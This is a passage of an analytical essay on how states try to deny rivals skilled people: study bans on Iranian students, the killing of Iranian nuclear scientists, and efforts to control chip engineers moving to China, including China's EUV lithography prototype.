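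It is very hard to stop a small team by controlling who may study. If Western countries had turned away nine out of ten of the 440 scientists Yugoslavia sent abroad in the 1950s, 44 would still have got in, about three times the size of Union Carbide's team. Not all of them would have had the right skills, but a government that wanted centrifuges could have chosen whom to send based on the skills it needed.

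Kemp would keep controls on equipment. He thinks they still hinder the spread of more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and that they add to the difficulties of states that run research badly, such as Libya and possibly Iraq. Yugoslavia also ran research badly, though it mostly pursued plutonium and so is not a direct test of his numbers. It had hundreds of trained scientists, but no one could get them to work together on a bomb that many of them did not want to build.

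## Study bans and the killing of scientists in Iran

By the spring of 2006 Iran's engineers were running linked centrifuges, so they already had much of the skill that other countries wanted to keep from them. Some foreign governments later restricted the nuclear programme's supply of people by barring Iranians from sensitive courses, and Israel did so by killing scientists who were already trained.

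### What the Security Council asked for

On 23 December 2006 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737. Paragraph 17 calls on states to "exercise vigilance and prevent specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in disciplines that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or to missiles for nuclear weapons (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment*, 2006).

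In Security Council resolutions, "decides" normally creates a legal duty, while "calls upon" is usually closer to a request. Paragraph 6 of the same resolution uses "decides" for training connected with banned equipment. A company therefore had a clear duty not to teach Iranians to run centrifuges, but a university physics course came under the weaker "calls upon" wording. States still had to report within 60 days on what they had done about teaching.

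The Council was stricter with North Korea. Resolution 2270 of March 2016 "decides" that states shall prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans, and it lists subjects such as advanced physics and aerospace engineering. Resolution 2321 added five more subjects that November, including materials science and electrical engineering.

### Britain's clearance scheme

Britain introduced its Academic Technology Approval Scheme on 1 November 2007. Students from outside Europe who wanted to take certain postgraduate courses had to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before applying for a visa. According to a First-tier Tribunal ruling in a dispute over the scheme's figures, officials assessed how useful the course would be to a weapons programme and whether the applicant's background, including nationality, gave cause for concern. A Denials Committee considered the harder cases.

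| Period | Approved | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2007 | 1,455 | 14 | 1.0% |
| 2008 | 9,548 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 2009 | 9,862 | 94 | 0.9% |
| 1 January–12 March 2010 | 1,005 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Total | 21,870 | 193 | 0.9% |

The Foreign Office gave 21,870 as the number of applications, but its yearly figures show that this was the number it approved. Refusals are an imperfect measure of how many people the scheme kept out. Several thousand applicants started the form but never finished it, and others may not have tried. But refused applicants could apply for a different course or study in another country.

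The figures cover all nationalities, so they do not show how many Iranians Britain turned away. A London law centre asked for a breakdown of refusals by nationality and subject. The Foreign Office replied that releasing it would reveal which countries it suspected and which courses were worth targeting. The tribunal sided with the government. The government has since given the same answer about Chinese applicants, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*.

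The scheme now covers researchers as well as students. According to the FCDO's official guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, it exempts citizens of 38 countries, including the United States and all EU members. An Iranian who also holds a passport from one of these countries needs no certificate.

### The Dutch ban and the courts

The Netherlands singled out Iranians. Slegers, in *How to keep out foreign researchers?*, describes a 2007 American embassy report in which a Dutch official said that the government could easily refuse a visa to an Iranian who wanted to study nuclear physics, but that judges were more likely to overturn a refusal for chemistry, biology or higher mathematics. Two ministers then asked universities to show "great restraint" in admitting Iranians. The universities of Twente and Eindhoven responded by excluding all Iranian students, before any regulation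 required it.

The regulation followed in 2008 and closed parts of some master's programmes to Iranian nationals without an exemption. It also barred Iranians from five nuclear sites. Kernenergie in Nederland lists these as the research reactors at Delft and Petten, the Borssele power station, a radioactive waste store and Urenco, whose centrifuge designs Khan had copied.

A student, a doctoral researcher and a professor, all dual Dutch-Iranian nationals, challenged the regulation and won in three courts. The district court ruled in February 2010 that the distinction by nationality lacked an objective and reasonable justification. The government appealed and kept applying the ban to everyone else, arguing that the ruling applied only to the people who had sued.

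The Supreme Court upheld the ruling on 14 December 2012. According to DutchNews.nl's *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012), the state had argued that it could not carry out the UN sanctions without treating Iranians differently. The court found this unconvincing because other countries had done so.

Article 103 of the UN Charter raised a more difficult question, because it gives a state's obligations under the Charter priority over its other treaties, which might include treaties against discrimination. The Supreme Court held that Dutch judges could still review whether sanctions measures complied with fundamental rights. In *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference*, Busstra (2014), who worked at the Dutch foreign ministry, objected that the court had borrowed this view from two European courts without reasoning of its own.

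By May 2013 the Dutch government had received only 13 requests for exemption, according to the education minister's answer in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jasper van Dijk (SP) en Van Meenen (D66)* (2013). Four of the students did not need an exemption, and the government refused seven of the other nine. This refusal rate is far higher than Britain's, but the applicants in the Netherlands were all Iranians seeking access to the most sensitive subjects, while the British scheme covered much of the world.

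After the ruling, the Dutch government required students and researchers of every nationality to get an exemption for sensitive subjects. It may also be lawful to refuse an individual Iranian because of where they studied. Germany denied a doctoral student a visa because her degree came from an Iranian university under EU sanctions. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held in her case that national authorities may refuse a visa on such grounds if they fear a threat to public security, ASIL reports.

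A rule that applies to everyone can still exclude Iranians in practice. In 2019 the Dutch government began screening researchers for links to Iran's missile programme, although the foreign minister said he had no reason to think knowledge had leaked. Slegers found that some Iranians waited more than nine months to learn whether they could stay. Several scientists at Delft, Twente and Eindhoven said they would stop hiring Iranians because they could not leave a post empty that long.

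### What came back in 2025

In 2015 the EU suspended its ban on sensitive teaching as part of the nuclear deal with Iran. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, and Resolution 1737 came back into force at the end of September. The Dutch government reinstated its own restrictions through a regulation in the official gazette, the Staatscourant, titled *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 26 februari 2026* (2026).

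The new rule bars universities from giving anyone, of any nationality, knowledge that could help Iran's nuclear or missile work unless that person has an exemption. It covers master's students and researchers but not undergraduates, and applies only to newcomers. The education minister must grant the exemption unless the risk is unacceptably high, and officials look for personal, academic or professional ties to Iran.

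The regulation lists 14 fields. The first 11 closely match the subjects the Security Council listed for North Korea in 2016, so the Dutch now apply the stricter UN list to Iran as well. One of the other three is non-linear solid mechanics, the field of Ton van den Boogaard at Twente. His group studies how materials deform when a shape is pressed into them, which is useful to car makers. He had told Slegers that his knowledge was not much use for rockets.

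### Whether the bans slowed Iran

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of these bans on Iran's nuclear programme. The known refusals are few. The Netherlands had made seven by 2013, and Britain made fewer than 200, across all nationalities, in the first 28 months of its scheme. If Kemp is right that a few dozen people can build a basic centrifuge plant, refusals on this scale could not have left Iran short of staff. They might have kept it from learning a narrow specialism that no Iranian university taught.

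Iran can also train many of its own people. Slegers reports that Dutch high-tech groups are generally eager to recruit graduates of Sharif University in Tehran, which is under sanctions. This suggests some students the bans kept out were already well trained.

A ban can help the programme it is meant to weaken. If nine in ten Iranian students would stay abroad after their studies, Iran would gain from sending them only if training made each returnee more than ten times as useful. Banning the whole group would keep the other nine in Iran, where the government could recruit them. A ban makes more sense for students whom a weapons institute has sent and expects back, which is a reason to check applicants individually.

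Iran's enrichment programme grew greatly after 2006 despite the restrictions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked. The bans did not stop the programme, but its growth does not show how fast it would have expanded without them.

### The plan to kill Heisenberg

In 1944, the United States considered killing a scientist to stop Germany from building a bomb. Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, describes how Moe Berg, a former baseball player working for American intelligence, attended a lecture by Werner Heisenberg in Zurich on 18 December. Berg had a pistol and orders to shoot Heisenberg on the spot if he said anything suggesting that the German bomb project was succeeding. Berg heard nothing of the kind. As they walked through the city afterwards, Heisenberg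 told him gloomily that Germany had all but lost the war.

Shooting Heisenberg would not have delayed a German bomb, because the army had given up the project almost three years earlier. A few weeks before the lecture, American investigators in Strasbourg had found papers indicating that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. Berg's orders at least required some evidence of danger before he fired, but he had to judge it from a physics lecture and might easily have misunderstood a remark.

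### The killings from 2010 to 2020

Between 2010 and 2012 attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers and wounded a fifth. Fakhrizadeh's killing followed in 2020.

| Date | Person | Work | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2010 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | Physicist, University of Tehran | Killed by a motorcycle bomb |
| 29 November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineer, Shahid Beheshti University | Killed by a bomb on his car |
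| 29 November 2010 | Fereydoon Abbasi | Nuclear physicist, Shahid Beheshti University | Wounded by a bomb on his car |
| 23 July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineer | Shot dead |
| 11 January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Official at the Natanz enrichment plant | Killed by a bomb on his car |
| 27 November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Head of Iran's former weapons project | Shot dead |

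Iran blamed Israel and the United States for the early attacks. The American government denied involvement, and Israel did not claim responsibility. Rehman attributes the series to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and says there was little doubt that Israel was involved in Fakhrizadeh's death. The killers shot him on a road outside Tehran with a remote-controlled machine gun that used AI.

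Some victims were more important to the programme than others. Iran's atomic energy organisation said that Ali-Mohammadi had never worked for it. Fakhrizadeh had led the effort to design a weapon, an effort that American intelligence and the IAEA believe Iran largely stopped in 2003. The Security Council put him and Abbasi on its sanctions list in March 2007.

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel openly killed scientists during its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025. Iranian media named six victims on the first day, including Abbasi and the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi. The Israeli military soon said it had killed nine. Joshua Zarka, the Israeli ambassador to France, later put the total at 14 or more, including physicists, chemists and engineers. The higher figures are Israeli claims, though Iran has confirmed several of the deaths.

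A second war began on 28 February 2026, with the United States and Israel both attacking from the start. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) recounts that the war killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other political and military leaders, and that Iran quickly replaced them. On 15 June, the United States and Iran announced a deal to halt the conflict.

Much less is certain about the scientists. *National Elites Day* (2026), published by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, honours scientists and academics killed in both wars. Press TV's *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA 10 days after martyrdom* (2026) names one of the dead as Mahsa Taheri, who worked on missiles. In Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026), an Iranian official puts the damage to research and higher education centres at about $1.9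 billion. These reports all come from the Iranian side, and they don't show how many weapons specialists died.

### The case that killing works

Rehman explains that officials have considered killing scientists worthwhile because they believed a few talented people have a disproportionate effect on technology. In Iran's case, the argument is strongest for veterans of the old weapons project. Iran had extensive written records, many of which Israel stole in 2018, but they could not replace the veterans' tacit knowledge. If the project really stopped in 2003, the veterans had little chance to pass that knowledge on.

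Killings may also discourage other scientists. A young physicist who has seen colleagues die might choose another field, and those who remain have to spend time on security. The deterrent effect is plausible, but there are no good figures on recruitment to Iran's programme.

However, a government with thousands of trained scientists can promote someone else when one is killed. Abbasi became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation less than three months after surviving the bomb on his car. Azoulay and colleagues found a fairly small effect when eminent academics died, which also suggests that the murdered Iranian scientists' colleagues could carry on, though a secret project with fewer experts might suffer more.

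There is some evidence that attacks harden resolve. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent, which Iran began in January 2021. It began enriching to 60 percent in April, just after sabotage at Natanz. The bill predated the killing, and Iran was also responding to American sanctions, so the killing was not the only reason for the increase. Iran's supply of near-weapons-grade uranium still grew quickly after the country lost its most important weapons scientist.

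Press TV's *‘Stronger than before’* (2026) makes a similar claim about the second war. It reports that a laser and plasma institute at Shahid Beheshti University resumed work within days of an attack on 3 April, and that its researchers vowed to continue with greater power. Press TV is state television, so it was very unlikely to report anything else, and an institute can resume some work without having recovered.

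### Estimates of the delay

No reliable estimate exists of how long the attacks of 2010 to 2012 delayed the programme. Enrichment continued to expand. Iran first enriched uranium to nearly 20 percent in February 2010, a month after Ali-Mohammadi's death, and by January 2012 it was doing so at a second plant. The programme might have grown faster without the killings, but the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked centrifuges at Natanz in the same period, so one cannot separate the two effects.

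The most specific claims about Fakhrizadeh's death come from unnamed intelligence sources quoted by The Jewish Chronicle in February 2021. They said that Iran expected to need six years to replace him fully, and that Israel believed his death had increased the time Iran would need to build a bomb from three and a half months to two years. Nobody outside the intelligence services can check these claims, and Israel had an obvious interest in presenting the killing as a success.

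Estimates of how far the June 2025 attacks set back Iran's nuclear program vary widely. Zarka, who represented the government that had killed the scientists, said that losing the whole group had set Iran back by a number of years. His is the only one of these estimates that is specifically about the scientists. A leaked preliminary assessment by American military intelligence put the effect of the strikes at a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

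These estimates also concern different parts of the work, since Grossi was discussing enrichment and Zarka meant turning enriched uranium into a weapon. In the earlier example of 30 designers who need 24 months, killing 14 would leave 16, who would need 45 months (720/16). That would delay the programme by 21 months if the enriched uranium were ready or nearly ready, but not at all if making it took 60 months. The real size of Iran's team is not public, so this example only illustrates how much the delay depends on when the uranium is ready.

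By the IAEA's usual measure, about 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium is enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran's June 2025 stock could supply about ten. If Iran can still reach that stock, the people who can design a weapon matter more than they did in 2010, when Iran had much less material. If the strikes buried or destroyed it, Iran needs years to enrich more and could train new designers in that time. The delays from the killings and the bombing therefore can't simply be added together. If each delays a different part of the work by two years and both parts proceed at the same time, the bomb is delayed by two years rather than four.

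Outsiders do not know which situation Iran is in. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA can no longer establish the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile. In November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The inspectors had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. This loss of information is a serious drawback of the attacks, and the estimates of delay leave it out.

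It is also unclear whether Iran had a bomb project to delay. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. If they were right, the killings reduced Iran's ability to build one later but may have given its leaders a stronger reason to try.

### Legal and moral objections

The killings of 2010 to 2020 took place outside open war. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Agnès Callamard, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, said that a targeted killing abroad in peacetime violates both the right to life and the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Defenders of the killings reply that Iran was already attacking Israel through armed groups, and that a state need not wait for an enemy to finish a nuclear weapon. That argument requires the danger to be imminent, which is hard to show if Iran had not decided to build a bomb.

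The law of war permits attacks on soldiers and on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 generally treats civilian weapons scientists as protected from attack. It notes that some experts doubted whether this protection could hold in extreme cases, such as that of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. Heisenberg is therefore close to the hardest case for the general rule, although he was not building a bomb.

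Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the scientists killed in 2025 were legitimate targets because they were helping Iran's government, which called for Israel's elimination, acquire the means to carry it out. His argument is more convincing for Fakhrizadeh, who was also an officer in the Revolutionary Guards, than for a university physicist with a small or uncertain role. Israel also struck some scientists at home, where relatives and neighbours died with them.

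Some defenders see killing a few scientists as a lesser evil than a war. They could make that argument in 2010, but it doesn't apply to the 2025 killings, which were part of an Israeli bombing campaign in which, by Iran's count, more than a thousand people died.

Other states could use the same justification. Rehman notes that some of the Iranian victims' work had civilian as well as military uses, and that a rival could say the same of American AI researchers' work. He thinks leading AI developers may come to be seen as legitimate targets, and the United States may have to protect them.

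## Chip engineers and China's semiconductor industry

A few dozen people may be enough to build a basic centrifuge plant, but a factory for advanced chips, known as a fab, needs thousands of engineers, as well as machines that only a handful of companies can make. The United States and its allies have tried to deny China the best machines and, to a lesser extent, the people who know how to build and run them.

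### What the engineers know

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the chip. If each of 500 steps leaves 99.5 percent of the chips intact, only about 8 percent will work at the end (0.995⁵⁰⁰). Raising the figure for each step to 99.9 percent increases the share that work, called the yield, to about 61 percent. Engineers improve the yield through a long series of small adjustments. Someone who has done this at another company knows which adjustments failed, and patents and manuals seldom record that.

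Experience can also partly make up for inferior machines. Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), shines light of a longer wavelength through water and can't print patterns as fine. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) explains that fabs can still use DUV to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. Chip makers use lengths like this as labels for each generation of their process, and a smaller number means denser circuits. Each extra exposure adds a chance of ruining the chip, so a fab with older machines needs good engineers more.

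Chinese companies have looked for these engineers mainly in Taiwan, home of the leading chip manufacturer, TSMC. According to the South China Morning Post's *Are Taiwan's job-hopping chip engineers traitors or patriots?*, Taiwanese engineers speak the same language as their recruiters and have worked in the world's most advanced fabs.

### Liang Mong-song at TSMC and Samsung

The best-known of these engineers is Liang Mong-song, who helped three companies catch up with or overtake their competitors. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) uses confidential court judgments to recount the first half of his career. Liang earned a doctorate at Berkeley, worked for the American chip maker AMD, and joined TSMC in 1992. Over 17 years TSMC paid him NT$627 million in salary, shares and bonuses. In 2006 he was a candidate for one of two posts as head of research, but TSMC chose other people and moved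 him to a less prestigious project. He later testified that this left him feeling "cheated, insulted and completely unappreciated".

Liang resigned in 2009, saying he wanted to teach in Taiwan. Six months later he was a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University, which is part of the Samsung group, in South Korea. He taught one three-hour course a week but spent 340 of 630 days in South Korea. TSMC's investigators found that he was teaching at Samsung's corporate college, inside its factory complex, and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees.

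TSMC had tried to pay him not to join a competitor. It held back half of his bonus shares, which he would forfeit if he joined one within two years of leaving. He assured TSMC that he would not join Samsung, so the company paid him more than NT$100 million in three instalments. Two months after the last payment, in July 2011, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's chip division.

TSMC sued later that year. It asked the court to bar Liang from disclosing its trade secrets, from telling Samsung about its research staff, and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. According to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), the first court granted the first two requests but refused the third because his non-compete agreement had expired in February 2011. The appeal court granted all three in May 2014, and the Supreme Court upheld its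 decision in 2015. No Taiwanese court had previously barred an executive from working for a competitor after such an agreement had expired.

The ruling came too late to deny Samsung much. In January 2015, while the order was in force but under appeal, Chen still described Liang as Samsung's chief technology officer. Samsung had started mass-producing its 14-nanometre chips the month before, at least six months ahead of TSMC's equivalent. Brokers expected TSMC to lose more than $1 billion in orders from Apple as a result.

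TSMC's main evidence was a comparison of finished chips under electron microscopes. Samsung had originally taken its technology from IBM, and its 65-nanometre chips looked like IBM's. Its next three generations looked more and more like TSMC's, with seven important parts of the process almost identical. This is good evidence that know-how reached Samsung, though TSMC had commissioned the study, which could not show who had brought it. Five of Liang's colleagues from TSMC had gone to Samsung with him. Samsung also had its own engineers and far more money than most companies trying to catch up.

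### SMIC from 2017

In October 2017 Liang joined SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Lien and Shen reported in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?* that he was expected to help the company start making FinFETs, the raised-fin transistors that chip makers use at about 16 nanometres and below. SMIC's most advanced production at the time was at 28 nanometres.

| Process generation | TSMC begins production | SMIC begins production |
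|---|---|---|
| 16 or 14 nanometres | 2015 | late 2019 |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | about 2021 |
| 2 nanometres | by 2026 | not reached |

SMIC went from 28 to 7 nanometres in about four years, which was fast for a company that had been well behind. Liang probably deserves some of the credit, since he had led work on FinFETs at both TSMC and Samsung. But SMIC had been developing a 14-nanometre process since 2015, with help from Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec. It had also drawn on TSMC's knowledge long before Liang arrived. In a 2006 lawsuit, TSMC accused SMIC of copying its documents "typographical error for typographical error", according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. The companies settled after a trial in 2009.

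SMIC could also buy good machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that Chinese companies bought from ASML and stockpiled before export restrictions took effect. SMIC knew that DUV machines could make these chips because TSMC had started using them to do so in 2018, a year before anyone used EUV commercially.

SMIC has made much less progress since then. Its latest process, N+3, is used to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, which went on sale in late 2025. Low and colleagues still put China's most advanced production at 7 nanometres in June 2026, eight years after TSMC reached that level. Liang's skill could help SMIC get more out of ASML's older machines, but could not replace the EUV machine that the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked ASML from selling to China in 2019.

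A small change to history, such as a better job offer from Samsung or TSMC, could have kept Liang out of SMIC, so this counterfactual does well on Fearon's test. SMIC might then have reached 7 nanometres a year or two later than it did, though this is a guess. It would have met the same obstacle afterwards.

### Deemed exports

American law can also restrict what an engineer learns without leaving the United States. A deemed export occurs when someone in the country shows controlled technology to a foreign national, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Consider a Chinese and an Iranian engineer, both on work visas, whose employer in California wants them to help develop an advanced AI chip. The employer has to work through these questions:

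1. Are they foreign persons? US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee protection do not count, so an engineer with a green card can see the technology without a licence.
2. Is the information controlled? Published information is exempt, as is most university research that is meant for publication. A company's confidential production methods may be controlled.
3. Will the engineers receive it? Explaining a method aloud counts as releasing it, and so does letting someone read the drawings or inspect equipment closely enough to learn how it works.
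4. Which country does the export go to? The answer is normally the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, here China and Iran.
5. Would sending the same technology to that country require a licence? If so, the employer needs one before showing it to the engineer.

The United States tightened its rules on advanced chips in October 2022, but the new licence requirement "do[es] not apply to deemed exports", as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states. The employer can therefore show the technology to the Chinese engineer without a licence, unless an older control also covers it, but would need one to email it to Shanghai. The employer does need a licence to show it to the Iranian, because the chips are also under anti-terrorism controls, which cover deemed exports, the National Law Review explains.

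The exemption makes some sense as talent policy. Chinese engineers who work for American companies add to American output, and making it harder for them to work there would give them a reason to return to China. The risk is that some will return anyway and take what they have learned with them.

### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, introduced the new rules over two weeks in October 2022. From 7 October, companies needed a licence to send China certain chipmaking machines. From 12 October, "US persons" needed one to support the production of advanced chips in China. From 21 October, companies also needed one to send China advanced AI chips. The bureau published the text on 13 October, after the rules on machines and US persons had taken effect.

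The clause on US persons dealt with a gap in the controls on equipment. American export law covers machines made in the United States or with enough American technology, but a fab might buy a machine the law does not cover and have an American install or repair it. The clause therefore applied to such machines when a US person approved their shipment, delivered them or serviced them. It covered fabs making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, or advanced memory chips.

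US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. The restrictions covered a Taiwanese-born engineer in Shanghai who held a green card, but not a Dutch engineer doing the same job. Clerical work such as preparing invoices remained legal. If a building housed both an advanced production line and an older one, the restrictions applied to the whole building.

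Similar earlier rules generally applied only to people who knew they were helping a weapons programme. The bureau argued that this had become too hard to establish, because China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry. For the most relevant kinds of equipment, people now needed a licence even if they did not know whether the fab made advanced chips.

There seems to be no public count of engineers who left their jobs because of the clause. Companies reacted quickly, and within days ASML had told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. But foreign suppliers could give the work to employees who were not US persons, so the clause inconvenienced these suppliers more than it deprived Chinese fabs of their help. The bureau also let some foreign companies keep operating their plants in China.

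Visual Compliance's *Recent changes to master list of specially designated nationals and blocked persons* notes that a later rule amended the controls on equipment in response to comments. The rule, published in October 2023, exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States or close partners such as the Netherlands and Japan, as long as the companies were not majority Chinese-owned. This clause therefore no longer stopped an American at ASML from serving Chinese fabs. It now mainly affects Americans who work for Chinese companies.

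The MATCH Act, which was introduced in Congress in April 2026 and was still a bill in August, would go much further. It would ban selling immersion DUV machines to SMIC and four other Chinese companies, and servicing those they already have, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. Complex machines need regular repairs by people who understand them, so withdrawing those people could gradually disable equipment China has already bought. Chinese fabs have prepared for this by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market.

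### Laws against poaching and theft

Taiwan has used its criminal law as well as civil suits. In 2022 it extended its National Security Act to trade secrets in technologies it considers critical. QOSHE's *Taiwan sentenced a former Tokyo Electron engineer to 10 years* (2026) reports that the first prosecution under the act for stealing chip technology ended on 27 April 2026. The court sentenced Chen Liming, a former engineer at the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, to 10 years in prison for taking TSMC's secrets. Prosecutors had asked for 14 years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Cracks Down on TSMC Tech Leak*.

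The secrets in this case were for Tokyo Electron, not China. *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron engineer to 10 years* says that the defendants wanted to help the company win more equipment orders from TSMC. Three former TSMC employees received between two and six years, and the court fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary NT$150 million. TSMC has also sued Lo Wei-jen, one of the two people it promoted over Liang in 2006. TechNode's *TSMC ex-executive accused of leaking trade secrets after joining Intel* (2025) reports that TSMC accuses him of looking at information about its most advanced processes before he retired and joined Intel, and that Intel denies the accusations. Taiwan's laws thus protect TSMC's lead over American and Japanese companies as well as Chinese ones.

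South Korea's law on industrial technology sets a minimum of three years in prison for taking a "national core technology" abroad for use there. A 2025 amendment raised the maximum fine to 6.5 billion won. Such laws deter people who intend to come home more than they deter those who settle in China, where Korean or Taiwanese courts cannot easily reach them.

The Netherlands has weaker controls on people, though its export controls on machines matter more than any other country's except perhaps America's. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but the company says it cannot control where they work after they leave, and European privacy laws limit how well it can track them. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets. He declared bankruptcy and continued to operate in Beijing with government support, according to Reuters' *Inside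 China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The Dutch government is preparing rules that would make "knowledge institutions" screen their staff, but screening new staff would not stop an engineer from taking a job in China after retiring.

### The machine in Shenzhen

Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. If accurate, the report describes the clearest test so far of what skilled people can do without their usual machines. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, mainly two people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese government did not comment.

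In 2019, China began a recruitment drive for chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). It particularly targeted recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers because they knew the technology and were freer to leave. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

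Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering an EUV machine would have been nearly impossible without ASML veterans. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence*, a Dutch report, similarly claims that it would have taken decades. Nobody can check either claim, because no comparable team has tried it without them. Both are plausible, however, because an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and someone who has assembled one knows how they fit together and which faults to expect.

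The project also needed foreign hardware, so it salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that concealed the buyer. Two people told Reuters that the prototype also used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts from ASML machines while a camera films each desk, and they get a bonus when they succeed. This way, the project can record skills that might otherwise be lost when the veterans stop working.

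### What the engineers could not supply

The engineers reproduced a source of EUV light, but it is weak. An ASML machine makes this light by firing lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, while a Chinese group in Harbin has reached about 100. Lin Nan, who used to lead ASML's work on light sources, heads another team. Its system turns 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light, but a commercial machine needs roughly 5.5 percent.

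In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. It produces 15 watts, a fortieth of the power of ASML's source. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it is three to five years from mass production. A dimmer source makes each exposure slower, so a fab using it would produce far fewer chips per machine even if everything else worked.

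The optics are a bigger problem. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines focus it with mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. IO+ writes that if one of these mirrors were as large as the Earth, its bumps would be smaller than the width of a hair. A Chinese institute in Changchun produced a replacement good enough to get the prototype running, but Reuters' sources said it still needed a lot of work.

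China's older types of lithography machine also depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the country's leading immersion DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. In July 2026 a state-owned company, Aishengna, began producing immersion machines, with about five planned for that year and 20 for 2027. ASML installs about 130 in a typical year. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that the Chinese machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. Tom's Hardware reports that late deliveries of components, many of them from Japan, have limited Chinese production.

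### From prototype to production

As of August 2026, the Shenzhen prototype had not yet printed a pattern on a silicon wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Neither date refers to commercial-scale production, which requires a machine to expose thousands of wafers accurately and quickly without breaking down. A machine's maker usually spends years working with a chip manufacturer to reach that level.

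ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long this could take. It built its first working prototype in 2001 and had early research machines by 2006, and commercial production with its EUV machines began in 2019. If the Shenzhen machine is about as advanced as ASML's first prototype, the same pace would lead to commercial production in 2043 (2025 + 18). If it is closer to the 2006 machines, production would start in 2038. Low and colleagues analyze ASML's experience in more detail and suggest the late 2030s as a starting point for forecasts.

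China could develop EUV machines faster than ASML did, since it knows that EUV works, employs people who have already solved some of the problems, and has lavish state funding. But ASML could buy from the best suppliers in the world, and had about 5,100 suppliers by 2025. China has to develop replacements for many of them or obtain their parts secretly. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, the South Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho, suspected that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless.

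If these forecasts are right, the former ASML engineers may have saved China years of work on the prototype without bringing commercial production close. If Chinese mirrors aren't ready until the late 2030s, much of the time saved on the light source won't make production start any sooner.

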